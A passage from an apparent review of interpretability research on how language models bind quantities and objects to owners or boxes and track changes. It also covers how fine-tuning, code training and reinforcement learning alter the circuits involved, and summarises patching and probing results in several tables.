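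Each test used 80 stories that the model answered correctly, so the results give little evidence of how errors arise. Prakash and colleagues also report the mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and on a separate set of belief stories. A lookback could fetch Mia's original 20 in the same way, but it could fetch the 15 she has after her gift only if the model had already calculated 15 and stored it at some token.

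*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gives further evidence that models reread a fact from its source when they need it. In its texts, each of two entities had one colour in reality and another in a painting. In Qwen and Pythia models, probes at one entity's token recovered that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, by 0.07 and 0.09, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. *Slot Machines* (2026) likewise finds that a single token position can carry information about several entities. A probe that recovers Ben's 9 from the activation at "Mia" therefore wouldn't show that the model had assigned his marbles to her.

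### When one person has several kinds of thing

If Mia has 20 marbles and 6 stickers, the order of the people isn't enough to pick the right number, because "first person" fits both. The grid that Dai and colleagues (2026) found could solve this, because each place in it, which they call a cell, has one coordinate for the entity and another for the relation.

Dai and colleagues used texts that had three entities with four relations each. In one text, Nick created a lamp, bought a brush, sold a mat, and liked a table best. They numbered the entities and relations in the order they first appeared, then used regression to find the directions in the model's activations that best predicted both numbers. Nick is entity 1 and selling is relation 3, so the mat belongs in cell (1, 3).

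To test whether models use the cells to retrieve answers, researchers gave them prompts containing an example of the relation, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the answer is the city where Jose lives. Shifting the relation coordinate at "Perm" by one step lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the city linked to Jose by the next relation. Shifting the entity coordinate at the queried name had the corresponding effect. The model apparently takes one coordinate from each word and combines them at the last token.

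This account mostly extends the order-based one, because both coordinates follow the order in which the text introduces things. But the relation coordinate reflects more than a relation's place in a sentence. Dai and colleagues listed the relations in a fixed order for the first entity and shuffled them for the other two. The grid kept its shape, and a readout fitted to shuffled texts still explained about 80% of the variation in the numbers for unshuffled ones. Meaning also affects the grid, since relations that mean nearly the same thing, such as hating a job and disliking it, had similar coordinates, which order alone wouldn't predict.

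In a word problem, that similarity might make "buys" and "gets" hard to tell apart. Buying and selling in these texts also don't change what anybody owns. Dai and colleagues leave open what happens when something changes role partway through. A readout fitted to one subject, such as cities, worked poorly on another until Dai and colleagues added a correction vector, so a readout like this probably wouldn't work on counts without refitting.

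### Other wordings and other models

The mix of positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval stayed the same when Gur-Arieh and colleagues randomly varied the wording among 12 phrasings, such as "is stored in" and "ended up in". The components that carry out the retrieval seem less stable. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for circuits using texts that put objects in lettered boxes and stop just before naming the contents of one box. Each circuit kept 5% of the connections between a model's components. Its score is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that it preserves. A score of 1 means the full preference remains, and scores can exceed 1.

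The experiments compared 101 pairs of circuits for this task, changing one feature of the text at a time. In 28 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's texts. In 70, only one did, and in the remaining three, neither did. Those three all involved questions about the last of eight boxes. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Circuit from | Tested on | Score | Score of the test texts' own circuit |
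|---|---|---|---|
| First box of eight | Last box of eight | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Last box of eight | First box of eight | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| Two pairs | Eight pairs | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| Eight pairs | Two pairs | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Pairs separated by commas | Pairs separated by full stops | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| Pairs separated by full stops | Pairs separated by commas | 0.53 | 1.10 |

A circuit found on two-pair texts misses part of what the model uses for eight pairs, but a circuit found on eight-pair texts doesn't miss part of what it uses for two. This would be expected if longer lists need extra mechanisms, and it makes short lists a poor basis for claims about long ones. The punctuation result is weaker evidence, because the circuit for full stops scored only 0.45 on its own texts. The losses were smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the circuit for the first box scored 0.52 on the last box.

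Word problems raise a further difficulty because they need both binding and arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for simple addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, but a circuit found using an equal mix of the two kinds of text scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Rai and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't imply a single mechanism. A circuit that reproduces a model's answers to word problems could likewise contain two separate mechanisms.

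Attention heads also differ in importance from model to model. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave three models with about a billion active parameters texts in which two people live in different cities, and asked for one person's city. Disabling the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points in OLMo and 37.6 in OLMoE, but only 5.8 in Pythia. In Pythia, Xu also disabled five heads that seemed to look up the city, judging by their attention patterns, and accuracy rose from 49% to 86.4%. Those heads attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one, and four of them attended mainly to the first token of the text.

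These findings are consistent with the nine-model result, because two models could both retrieve by position but use different heads to do it. The kind of information that models use seems to generalise, at least across the families tested, but a list of important heads from one small model is a much poorer guide to the next model. The balance between positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval may still vary with how a model represents token order. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) proposes measuring it as the rate of positional retrieval divided by the combined rate of lexical and reflexive retrieval.

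### Equal numbers and repeated numbers

Word problems often repeat numbers. Mia and Ben may both start with 20 marbles, or Ana may start with 5 and Mia may give Ben 5. The predictions below are inferences from how each mechanism works, not experimental results.

| Mechanism | Mia and Ben both have 20 | Ana has 5, and Mia gives Ben 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Keeps the two 20s apart, but a slip to Ben's pair goes unnoticed | Keeps the two 5s apart by their place in the text |
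| Lexical | Keeps them apart by name | "Ana" leads to her 5, but "Mia" leads to both her 20 and the 5 she gives |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "20" fits both | A pointer to "5" fits both the count and the gift |
| Cells | Two cells hold the same number | The gift needs one cell for Mia and another for Ben |

Equal starting counts should do little harm when the question is how many marbles Mia has, because retrieving either 20 gives the right number. They matter more when a number identifies a person, as in "the child with 20 marbles in a red bag". Repeating the 5 is riskier, because a model that confuses Ana's count with Mia's gift could retrieve the right digit but add it where it should subtract.

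The prediction for reflexive pointers is based on a result of the patching experiment. The pointer to "pie", taken from a text where pie was in the second pair, still worked in a list where pie was in the third. The pointer therefore seems to identify a word rather than a position, so it would be ambiguous if the word occurred twice. In an ordinary run, the positional or lexical signal might resolve the ambiguity.

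None of these retrieval studies tested what happens when two people have the same number of items. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made all the items in a list different, and Dai and colleagues gave each attribute a single owner and relation. The nearest result comes from Feng and Steinhardt, who used sentences in which Carol and Samuel both come from Italy and found that exchanging markers still switched nearly every answer. A closer test would give Mia 20 marbles in a red bag and Ben 20 in a blue one, then ask for the colour of Mia's bag. The colour would show whose 20 the model had found, since the number is the same for both.

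## Training comparisons: what fine-tuning changes

All the retrieval experiments so far used models that had finished training. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on narrower data, such as sums or conversations. If fine-tuning improves retrieval, researchers can compare the model before and after to see whether it learned a new mechanism or strengthened an old one. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* and concluded that fine-tuning mostly strengthens a mechanism the model already has.

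This version of the box task has no events. Each text lists seven objects, each in its own lettered box, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the" for the model to complete. Because the object comes before the box in the list but after it in the final sentence, the model can't just copy whatever followed the same words earlier. The task is like asking for a starting count in the marble story, before anyone gives any marbles away.

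Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B, an open model from 2023, with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was trained further on conversations shared by users. Goat-7B was trained on computer-generated arithmetic using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. FLoat-7B was trained on the same arithmetic with all its weights free to change.

Llama answered 66% of the questions correctly and Vicuna 67%, while Goat and FLoat, which were fine-tuned on arithmetic, both reached 82%. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%. The large gain from arithmetic training is surprising, since sums contain no boxes or owners. Long sums may train a model to fetch the right digit from the right place, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

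### Four groups of attention heads

To find the circuit in Llama, Prakash and colleagues replaced the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a text about other boxes and objects. Working backwards from the output, they kept the paths whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer. After they dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, 72 heads remained in four groups, counting a head twice if it works at two positions.

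| Group | Heads | Where they work | What they carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The box's letter in the list | Unclear, but they attend to that box's part of the list |
| Position detectors | 20 | The box's letter in the question | The object's position |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last word of the text | The object's position |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last word of the text | The object itself |

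When the question is about Box F, structure readers gather information at the "F" in the list. Position detectors bring it to the "F" in the question, and position transmitters bring the result to the last word. Value fetchers then use that result to attend to "apple" and copy the word. The object therefore comes directly from where the text mentions it, not from a copy stored at the box's letter.

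The descriptions in the last column come from patching. For example, the original text might list a document, a pot and a cross, while a second text lists a book, a cup and a computer in other boxes and asks about its third box. If copying the outputs of a group of heads from the second text makes the model answer "cross", those heads carry the position "third". If the model answers "computer", they carry the object. Another test checked for the box's letter. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and five of the seven transmitters carried position. None of the tests gave a clear result for the structure readers.

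These tests would have missed the reflexive mechanism because the original list contains no "computer" for a reflexive pointer to refer to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that this mechanism matters most when the answer comes first in each pair, as it does here.

"Position" also doesn't mean a simple word count. In a further test, Prakash and colleagues copied the transmitters' output from altered texts. With filler at the start, the answer moved to the expected object 35% of the time. When the second text reversed the relevant pair, as in "Box C contains the disk", the rate was only 16%, close to guessing. Wording varies far more in word problems than in these lists, so this route may be less dependable there.

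### How much the base circuit recovers

Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72-head circuit in all four models, replacing the output of each remaining attention head with its average. The last column is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Further training | Full model | Base circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
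| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got at most 1% right, so the fine-tuned models still use much of the original circuit. But that circuit contributes less to the improvement than the shares suggest. Goat gained 16 points over Llama, while the base circuit inside Goat scores only seven points above Llama. On this rough count, the original heads account for less than half of the gain, and the rest depends on other heads.

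Separate searches in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads each. Prakash and colleagues describe these as approximate supersets of the Llama circuit and take them as a sign that fine-tuning added components, but each contains only 54 of the Llama circuit's 72 heads. The circuits also differ in size partly because the researchers started with 200 heads in each fine-tuned model and 90 in Llama, before removing the unhelpful ones. For structure readers, they started with 40 in each fine-tuned model and 5 in Llama.

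I find a result from their appendix more persuasive.

When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat's 175 heads inside the original Llama, accuracy rose from 66% to 77% without further training. Much of Goat's ability was apparently already present in Llama, but other heads interfered with it. The researchers suspect that some heads push the model away from the correct answer. FLoat's circuit raised Llama's accuracy only to 69%, though, so the benefit depends on which heads remain.

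Even the larger circuits are incomplete. With all of FLoat's value fetchers removed, the full model still answered correctly 51% of the time, so other heads can evidently fetch the object too.

### Patching from one model into another

Ordinary activation patching runs one model on two texts. To find out what fine-tuning had improved, Prakash and colleagues instead ran two models on the same text and copied activations from one into the other, a method they call cross-model activation patching. Because the text is identical, any difference between the activations must come from training.

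Copying the value fetchers' output from Goat or FLoat into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the position transmitters' output also raised it substantially. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models carry richer information about position and are better at fetching the object. Llama could use the copied activations, which is good evidence that the fine-tuned models still work in much the same way as Llama, since the patches could easily have failed if fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes this information.

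The value-fetcher result is weaker evidence of where the improvement began. These heads write the object almost directly to the output, so copying them also carries over any improvement from earlier steps. The transmitter result is more specific, but the better position information could also have come from earlier in the model. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats cross-model patching as a way to find where a signal flows after some component has written it, rather than where it originates. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) adds that patches can mislead by opening pathways that are normally dormant.

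A similar result comes from indirect object identification, in which a model has to work out, for instance, that John gave the drink to Mary. Also using patches between models, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on this task strengthened the heads of the existing circuit.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found a limit to such transfers. They copied the keys and values that a fine-tuned model had stored while reading, then had the base model continue from them. Habits such as answering in German generally transferred, but skills such as extracting data records mostly didn't. They also found that trained skills depend mainly on the weights in use during the answer. This fits the box result, since the value fetchers and position transmitters work at the last word, where the model produces its answer.

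All of this evidence about boxes comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and its descendants, on one task in which no objects are transferred. Tang and colleagues later found that adding an object to a box uses a similar circuit. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* reports comparable groups of heads in four newer Gemma and Llama models, but all four were instruction-tuned, so they provide no comparison with an untuned model. The original experiment doesn't show that arithmetic training helps a model subtract what Mia gives away from her count.

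### Code, mathematics and instructions

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* tested whether further training also helps when the contents of the boxes change. It found clear gains from code but no consistent gain from mathematics. The comparison included Llama-7B and FLoat-7B, so differences between models can't explain why the arithmetic-trained model did well in one study and poorly in the other.

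| Test | Llama-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven boxes, no events, reversed wording | 66% | 82% |
| No event affects the queried box | 97.9% | 89.3% |
| At least one event affects the queried box | 4.3% | 5.9% |

The first row is from Prakash and colleagues, and the other two are from the later study. In the later test, the list and the answer both use the form "Box 0 contains the car", so a model can copy the answer when nothing has changed. Llama does this almost perfectly, and FLoat is nearly nine points worse. FLoat's advantage appears only when the model has to match an object with a box across two different wordings. The tests also differ in prompts and scoring, as the later one shows two worked examples and requires the exact contents of a box, which can include several objects.

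Once an event affects the box, both models do worse than a baseline that guesses among objects mentioned with that box. Arithmetic training may therefore have improved FLoat's retrieval of stated facts without giving it any useful ability to update them.

The kind of mathematics might matter too. Goat and FLoat learned from bare arithmetic, whereas OpenMathMistral learned from 1.8 million solutions to mathematics problems, some from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The GSM8K problems are much more like the marble story, yet OpenMathMistral usually did worse on boxes than the Mistral model it came from. Llemma-34B, which was trained further on mathematical text, scored 47.9% on boxes with at least one event, compared with 45.5% for its code-trained predecessor. Neither result suggests that training on mathematics reliably teaches a model to track changes.

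However, this comparison between code and mathematics is unfair. Code Llama trained on 500 billion tokens of additional code, while OpenMathMistral's data were about a hundredth of that size or less. DeepSeek-Math trained on a more comparable 120 billion tokens of mathematics, but it started from a model that had already trained on code, and it did about as well as that model. If it had already learned most of what it could about tracking from code, training on mathematics would have added little.

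The gains from code also varied by model, and were clear in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model but small in the smallest Llama 2 model and Gemma. Kim and Schuster had suggested that code helps because writing it correctly requires keeping track of variables. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) offers some qualified support. It fine-tuned a small Qwen model on records of Python sessions in which variables exchange values, and found that transformers needed the records to print the current values frequently, whereas word problems seldom state current values.

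Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, brought fairly consistent gains on the boxes task to models without extra code training, but mixed results to code models. Drożdż and Heilbron tested OLMo 2 models in two ways to separate tracking from the ability to answer questions. Instruction tuning improved written answers by as much as 52.4 points. It didn't make the models better at assigning a higher probability to the correct continuation of a story, and the smallest model's accuracy on this second test fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. A higher score after instruction tuning may therefore mean only that the model has become better at reporting what it already tracked.

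### Training on tasks the model can't do

Llama already got two thirds of the box questions right before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks with much more room for improvement. They worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B and trained it directly on five kinds of mathematics.

| Task | Before | After full fine-tuning |
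|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 79.2% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues treated the model as a network whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the connections between them. At each stage of training, they found a circuit made up of 5% of the edges. They then measured how much it changed from one stage to the next:

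Δ_S = (1/n) Σ (Δs_t / S_0) × 100%

Here Δs_t is the number of nodes or edges that changed at step t, S_0 is the number in the first circuit, and n is the number of steps. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes in the three highlighted tasks. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. The changes became smaller as training went on.

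Some of the gap between edges and nodes may come from how circuits are defined. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its important edges does, so its other edges can be added or removed without changing the node count. The measure also counts an edge that disappears and later returns as two changes.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the changed connections matter. Wang and colleagues gave more trainable capacity to the five layers where connections had changed most. On addition and subtraction, this version of LoRA scored 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. On number sequences, the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%.

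Wang and colleagues' findings conflict less than they suggest with the earlier claim that fine-tuning only adds some components to a circuit. Both studies found that many of the original components remained in use, and Prakash and colleagues didn't count changes in individual connections, so they could have missed extensive rewiring. The starting points were also very different. A circuit for addition in a model that gets 18% of problems right mostly reproduces wrong answers, so there is less of a working mechanism to preserve.

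For word problems, whether fine-tuning strengthens existing links or forms new ones may depend on the part of the task. A model that already links Mia to 20 but sometimes retrieves Ben's 9 could improve by strengthening that link. A model that can't update the counts at all when one person gives items to another might need new connections. Neither experiment tests this, because one involves owners but no arithmetic, and the other involves only arithmetic.

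### Learning to bind from scratch

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch to study how binding develops. The training data were short programs, each with 16 assignments followed by a question about one variable. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the question is about z, the model has to follow the chain back to 8. Chains had up to four steps, and other chains served as distractors. Learning went through three phases, with sharp jumps between them.

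| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Gives a digit, usually the wrong one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Often gives the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99.9% by the end | Follows the chain of assignments |

The shortcut in the second phase worked well because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. When the answer was on the first line, the model was right more than 90% of the time. Its overall score of 56% could easily have been mistaken for partial tracking. All six training runs, each from a different random start, showed the same three phases.

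The model kept using the first-line shortcut after it had learned to follow chains. Wu and colleagues traced this shortcut by changing the number at the start of a chain and patching the resulting activations into the original run. When the answer was on the first line, the model still moved the number directly to the end of the program after the first layer. It used the general mechanism when this shortcut would have given the wrong answer. The second-line shortcut mattered only early in training.

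Because the finished model kept the shortcut, its accuracy fell sharply on programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines when the answer was on the first line. When the answer was further down, the model could follow chains of up to 13 steps, although it had trained on at most four. A model trained on word problems could have a similar weakness if the first number is usually the relevant one, and tests with the same structure as the training problems wouldn't reveal it.

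The values here are numbers, unlike the attributes in the earlier marker experiments. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions in the activations that encode the number and 26 that encode the variable's name. Swapping activations along only those directions changed the answer as expected in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. So, at least in this small model, a number and its owner can occupy largely separate parts of an activation.

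Probes at the ends of lines recovered only 30.9% of the assigned variables' values, and the complete state 8.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the model tracks only the assignments it needs. But a transformer processes each line without access to the question that comes later. When the 8 moves from "b = 8" to "q = b", the model must be resolving q before the question names a variable. The state may be spread across many lines, which would make it hard to recover from any single position. These programs never add to or subtract from a value, so they show how a model can pass a number along a chain, but not how it could turn Mia's 20 into 15.

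### Reinforcement learning

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Searches found no study that follows a binding circuit through this training. Studies of mathematics problems give only indirect evidence about whether the training would strengthen the existing circuit or build a new one.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. In the three pairs trained with standard reinforcement learning, connections generally became stronger and importance spread across more of them. The fourth pair used direct preference optimization, which learns from preferred and rejected answers, and didn't show this pattern. The comparison used only problems that both models in a pair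 solved, so it can't show which changes allowed a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Two other studies favour the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of existing abilities. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steered base models by adding vectors to their activations. Steering closed most of the performance gap between base models and models trained with reinforcement learning, while altering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. It closed less of the gap for models that had learned by imitating another model's solutions, which suggests that imitation taught them more new abilities.

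In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K word problems at 13 stages of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model found the right answer at least once for 94.5% of problems early on and 96.9% later, though some of those answers may have been lucky.

Bangera and Gupta also planted mistakes in the model's written solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect them from later activations. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every training stage, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another probe distinguished early training stages from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but could barely do so during the working. Training therefore seems to have changed how the model produces its answer more than how it represents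 these mistakes. However, accuracy rose by only three points, so there was little improvement to explain, and the planted mistakes were calculation errors, not quantities assigned to the wrong owner.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found some evidence that training creates new mechanisms. It identified features that training amplified, as well as 13 that had no measurable role in reasoning in the first few stages of training but a clear one by the end. It is unknown whether any of them help a model keep track of owners.

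## Circuit studies of events: adding, removing, moving and swapping

The circuits in the training studies look up an object in a list of boxes whose contents never change. Tang and colleagues studied boxes whose contents do change, using the open models Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They used the standard box task and named each object before its box to prevent simple copying. The texts end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

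### When the state exists

A model could build up the state step by step either across the text as it reads or across its layers once it reaches the question. Tang and colleagues compare each possibility with a competing hypothesis.

| | Step by step | Gathered together |
|---|---|---|
| Across the text | The model updates every box as it reads, so the last token holds the contents of all seven | The model waits for the question, so the last token holds only the contents of the queried box |
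| Across the layers | The model applies the events on that box in order, so earlier contents appear in earlier layers | The model combines the events in parallel, so earlier and final contents appear in much the same layers |

They trained probes on the activation at the final "the" to test the hypotheses in the top row. For each of 100 objects, a global probe predicted which of the seven boxes held it, if any, while a local probe predicted only whether it was in the queried box. The scores include only objects that appear in the text, since the rest are easy to predict.

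In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is 0.5). Other probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so information about the other boxes' objects does reach the last token, but information about which box holds each object mostly does not. The results for Llama-3.1-70B also favoured gathering.

The 0.9 accuracy is less impressive than it looks because most of the objects in a text are in other boxes, so a probe that usually answers "no" will usually be right. In the paper's appendix, Tang and colleagues trained similar probes on the box number in each operation sentence, to see whether the model had worked out what that box contained at that point. These probes were 88% accurate, almost the same as at the end of the text, but they found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the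 objects they placed there were correct. At the final "the", the figures were 63% and 57%. The contents of a box are evidently much easier to read once the question has named it.

This comparison is limited because the probes on the operation sentences used only the model's last layer. In the middle of a text, that layer mostly serves to predict the next word, so the probes could have missed a running state held in earlier layers.

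For the bottom row of the table, Tang and colleagues trained separate probes for the contents of the queried box after each event that affected it. In both CodeLlama and Llama-3.1-70B, the earlier contents were readable in roughly the same layers as the final contents. If the models had applied the events in order, the earliest contents should have been readable in the earliest layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant events in parallel when they reach the question.

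The models were not very good at the task without worked examples in the prompt. CodeLlama gave the exact contents for only 12.6% of non-empty boxes that one event had affected. Llama-3.1-70B got 28.8% right, with empty boxes included. Two worked examples raised Llama to 91.3%, and it got 57.3% right after seven events on the box. The layer probes used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so their results don't only reflect failures. A model with a better prompt may still do something else, and some of the paper's other results do change when the prompt includes examples.

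### Adding an object

Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama retrieves an object added to a box, such as the watch in "Put the watch into Box 1," and compared this with how it retrieves the peach that was in Box 1 from the start. In both cases, the model uses the four groups of attention heads that earlier work found for boxes whose contents don't change.

The two routes share many of the heads at the last word, which receive the object's position and fetch the object, but few of the heads that work earlier, at the box numbers. The circuit still worked well when the researchers replaced the earliest group of heads in one route with its counterpart from the other, so different heads seem to do the same job of connecting an object to the box in its sentence.

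The position of an added object is also encoded in the same form as the position of an object from the opening list. Tang and colleagues found the directions in the activations that carry position for objects in the opening list and used them to patch the position of an added object. This worked about as well as using directions found for added objects. For retrieval, then, adding the watch to Box 1 is much like stating at the outset that it is there.

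CodeLlama had more trouble combining the two objects. In texts with one added object, its most likely next word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it gave the complete contents only 19% of the time. It tended to list either the original objects or the added ones, rarely both. This matters for quantities because a solver needs both Ben's original 9 marbles and the 5 he receives.

### Removing an object

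Removal is harder to study, because success means a word doesn't appear. Tang and colleagues compared the model's score for an object with and without a sentence removing it. Surprisingly, the removal sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, perhaps by making it clearer that the answer should be an object. The removed object's score rose least, so it fell in the ranking.

It also fell when the removal sentence named a different box from the one in the question, so a good part of the effect does not depend on which box is named. The drop was smaller than for a removal from the queried box, so some of the suppression may be box-specific.

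To locate the signal, the researchers trained probes to classify each pairing of an object with a box as never present, present or removed. In a removal sentence, both the object's token and the box number carried this information. The researchers then erased it from one token at a time and let the model answer. Erasing it at the object in the early layers made the model answer as if the object had not been removed, while erasing it at the box number had no effect, even across many layers at once.

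CodeLlama therefore has information about which box lost the object but doesn't seem to use it. It instead uses a tag on the object that means "removed", whichever box the sentence names. In later operation sentences, the information at the box number also became harder to read, while the tag on the object stayed about equally clear. That may be part of why the model relies on the tag, though Tang and colleagues leave its origin open.

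They also couldn't find how the tag lowers the object's score later. Patching positional information from the whole removal sentence changed the answer as expected only about 15% of the time, so the tag probably doesn't work through the route that retrieves objects. The tag also doesn't seem to come from training on code. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which Tang and colleagues count as models without code training, showed the same drop for objects removed from other boxes, while Llama-2-7B didn't.

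### Moving an object

A move combines the mechanisms for removing and adding. After "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the word "apple" carries a removal tag, and the number of the new box carries a signal that the apple is there. Erasing the tag makes the model place the apple in Box 0 again, and erasing the signal makes it stop placing the apple in Box 1.

If the tag suppresses the apple everywhere, it is unclear why the model can still find it in Box 1. The signal at the new box presumably outweighs the tag, but the experiments don't directly measure their relative strength.

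### Three failures the tag predicts

The tag does no harm in the standard box task, so Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where they expected it to do harm.

In the first kind of text, the hat is in Box 3, a sentence removes the hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3. In the second, Box 0 and Box 3 both contain a pill, a sentence removes the pill from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3. In the third, the peach is moved from Box 1 to Box 0, and the question is about Box 0. The correct answer includes the object in all three cases. The table shows how often the models wrongly left it out, and how many of those errors went away when the researchers erased the tag.

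| | CodeLlama-13B errors | Errors repaired | Llama-3.1-70B errors | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

Predicting these failures from the model's internals before testing for them strongly supports the global tag. The wrong-box texts are the weakest of the three cases because they're odd. A person told to remove the hat from Box 0, when the only hat is in Box 3, might well decide the instruction meant Box 3. Texts in which two boxes each contain a pill aren't odd, and even the larger model lost the second pill in more than a quarter of them.

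Llama handled returned objects almost perfectly, so it can evidently use the order of events. Its 50% repair rate in that row means little because it made only about three errors (1% of 300 texts). CodeLlama's 24% is more informative. Tang and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama's failures on returned objects come partly from not putting the two events in order, which erasing a tag can't fix.

The repair also isn't a general remedy, because the reported result is for the best single layer and someone has to know in advance that the tag is causing the error. Erasing the tag on the pill restores the pill in Box 3, but the same mechanism would presumably also restore the pill that did leave Box 0.

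### Swapping the contents of two boxes

A swap names the boxes but not their contents, so a model can't just tag the right word. Oh and Demberg (2026) studied this case in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of Boxes R and S are then swapped, and the model has to say what Box R contains.

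The model could rewrite the state straight after the swap, so that R now goes with the sock and S with the rabbit. Or it could leave the original pairs alone and look in a different place when the question comes. Oh and Demberg's evidence favours the second account, which they describe with the binding identifiers from the marker experiments. Suppose the pairs have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the swap exchanges the contents of boxes i and j. A question about box k then goes to the pair ρ(k):

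ρ(k) = j if k = i

ρ(k) = i if k = j

ρ(k) = k otherwise

Here i is 0 and j is 1. A question about Box R starts from index 0, which the remapping changes to 1, so the answer is the object in pair 1, the sock. A question about Box T starts from index 2, which the remapping leaves unchanged, so the answer is the toy. This process does not require a new link between the sock and Box R.

The researchers traced how information moved through the model by patching activations between texts that differed in one word. In Gemma2-9B, the object's identity went from its original mention to the end of the prompt without passing through the box names. Information about the boxes took a longer route, through the swap sentence and the question. This suggests that the model did not rewrite the pairs after the swap, because information about the sock should then have reached the answer through the updated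 Box R.

They also patched the full stop after the swap sentence. If the model had finished updating the state by then, copying that activation from another text should have changed the answers about all three boxes. The patch had a limited effect, mainly on the box in the original question. Patching the colon after "Answer" had a stronger and more consistent effect, but this is weaker evidence because the activation there may already contain a finished answer. The pattern was the same with five boxes and an extra, distracting swap.

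### The heads that apply a swap

Oh and Demberg then looked for a small circuit that could do the task alone. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough for 0.89 accuracy, compared with 1.00 for the full model. They counted an answer as correct if the right object scored highest among the candidates, so guessing among three objects would give about 0.33.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
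|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Accuracy doesn't capture everything the circuits lose. In Gemma2-9B, the right answer's average lead over the other candidates, measured on the model's internal scale, fell from 8.87 in the full model to 2.76 in the circuit.

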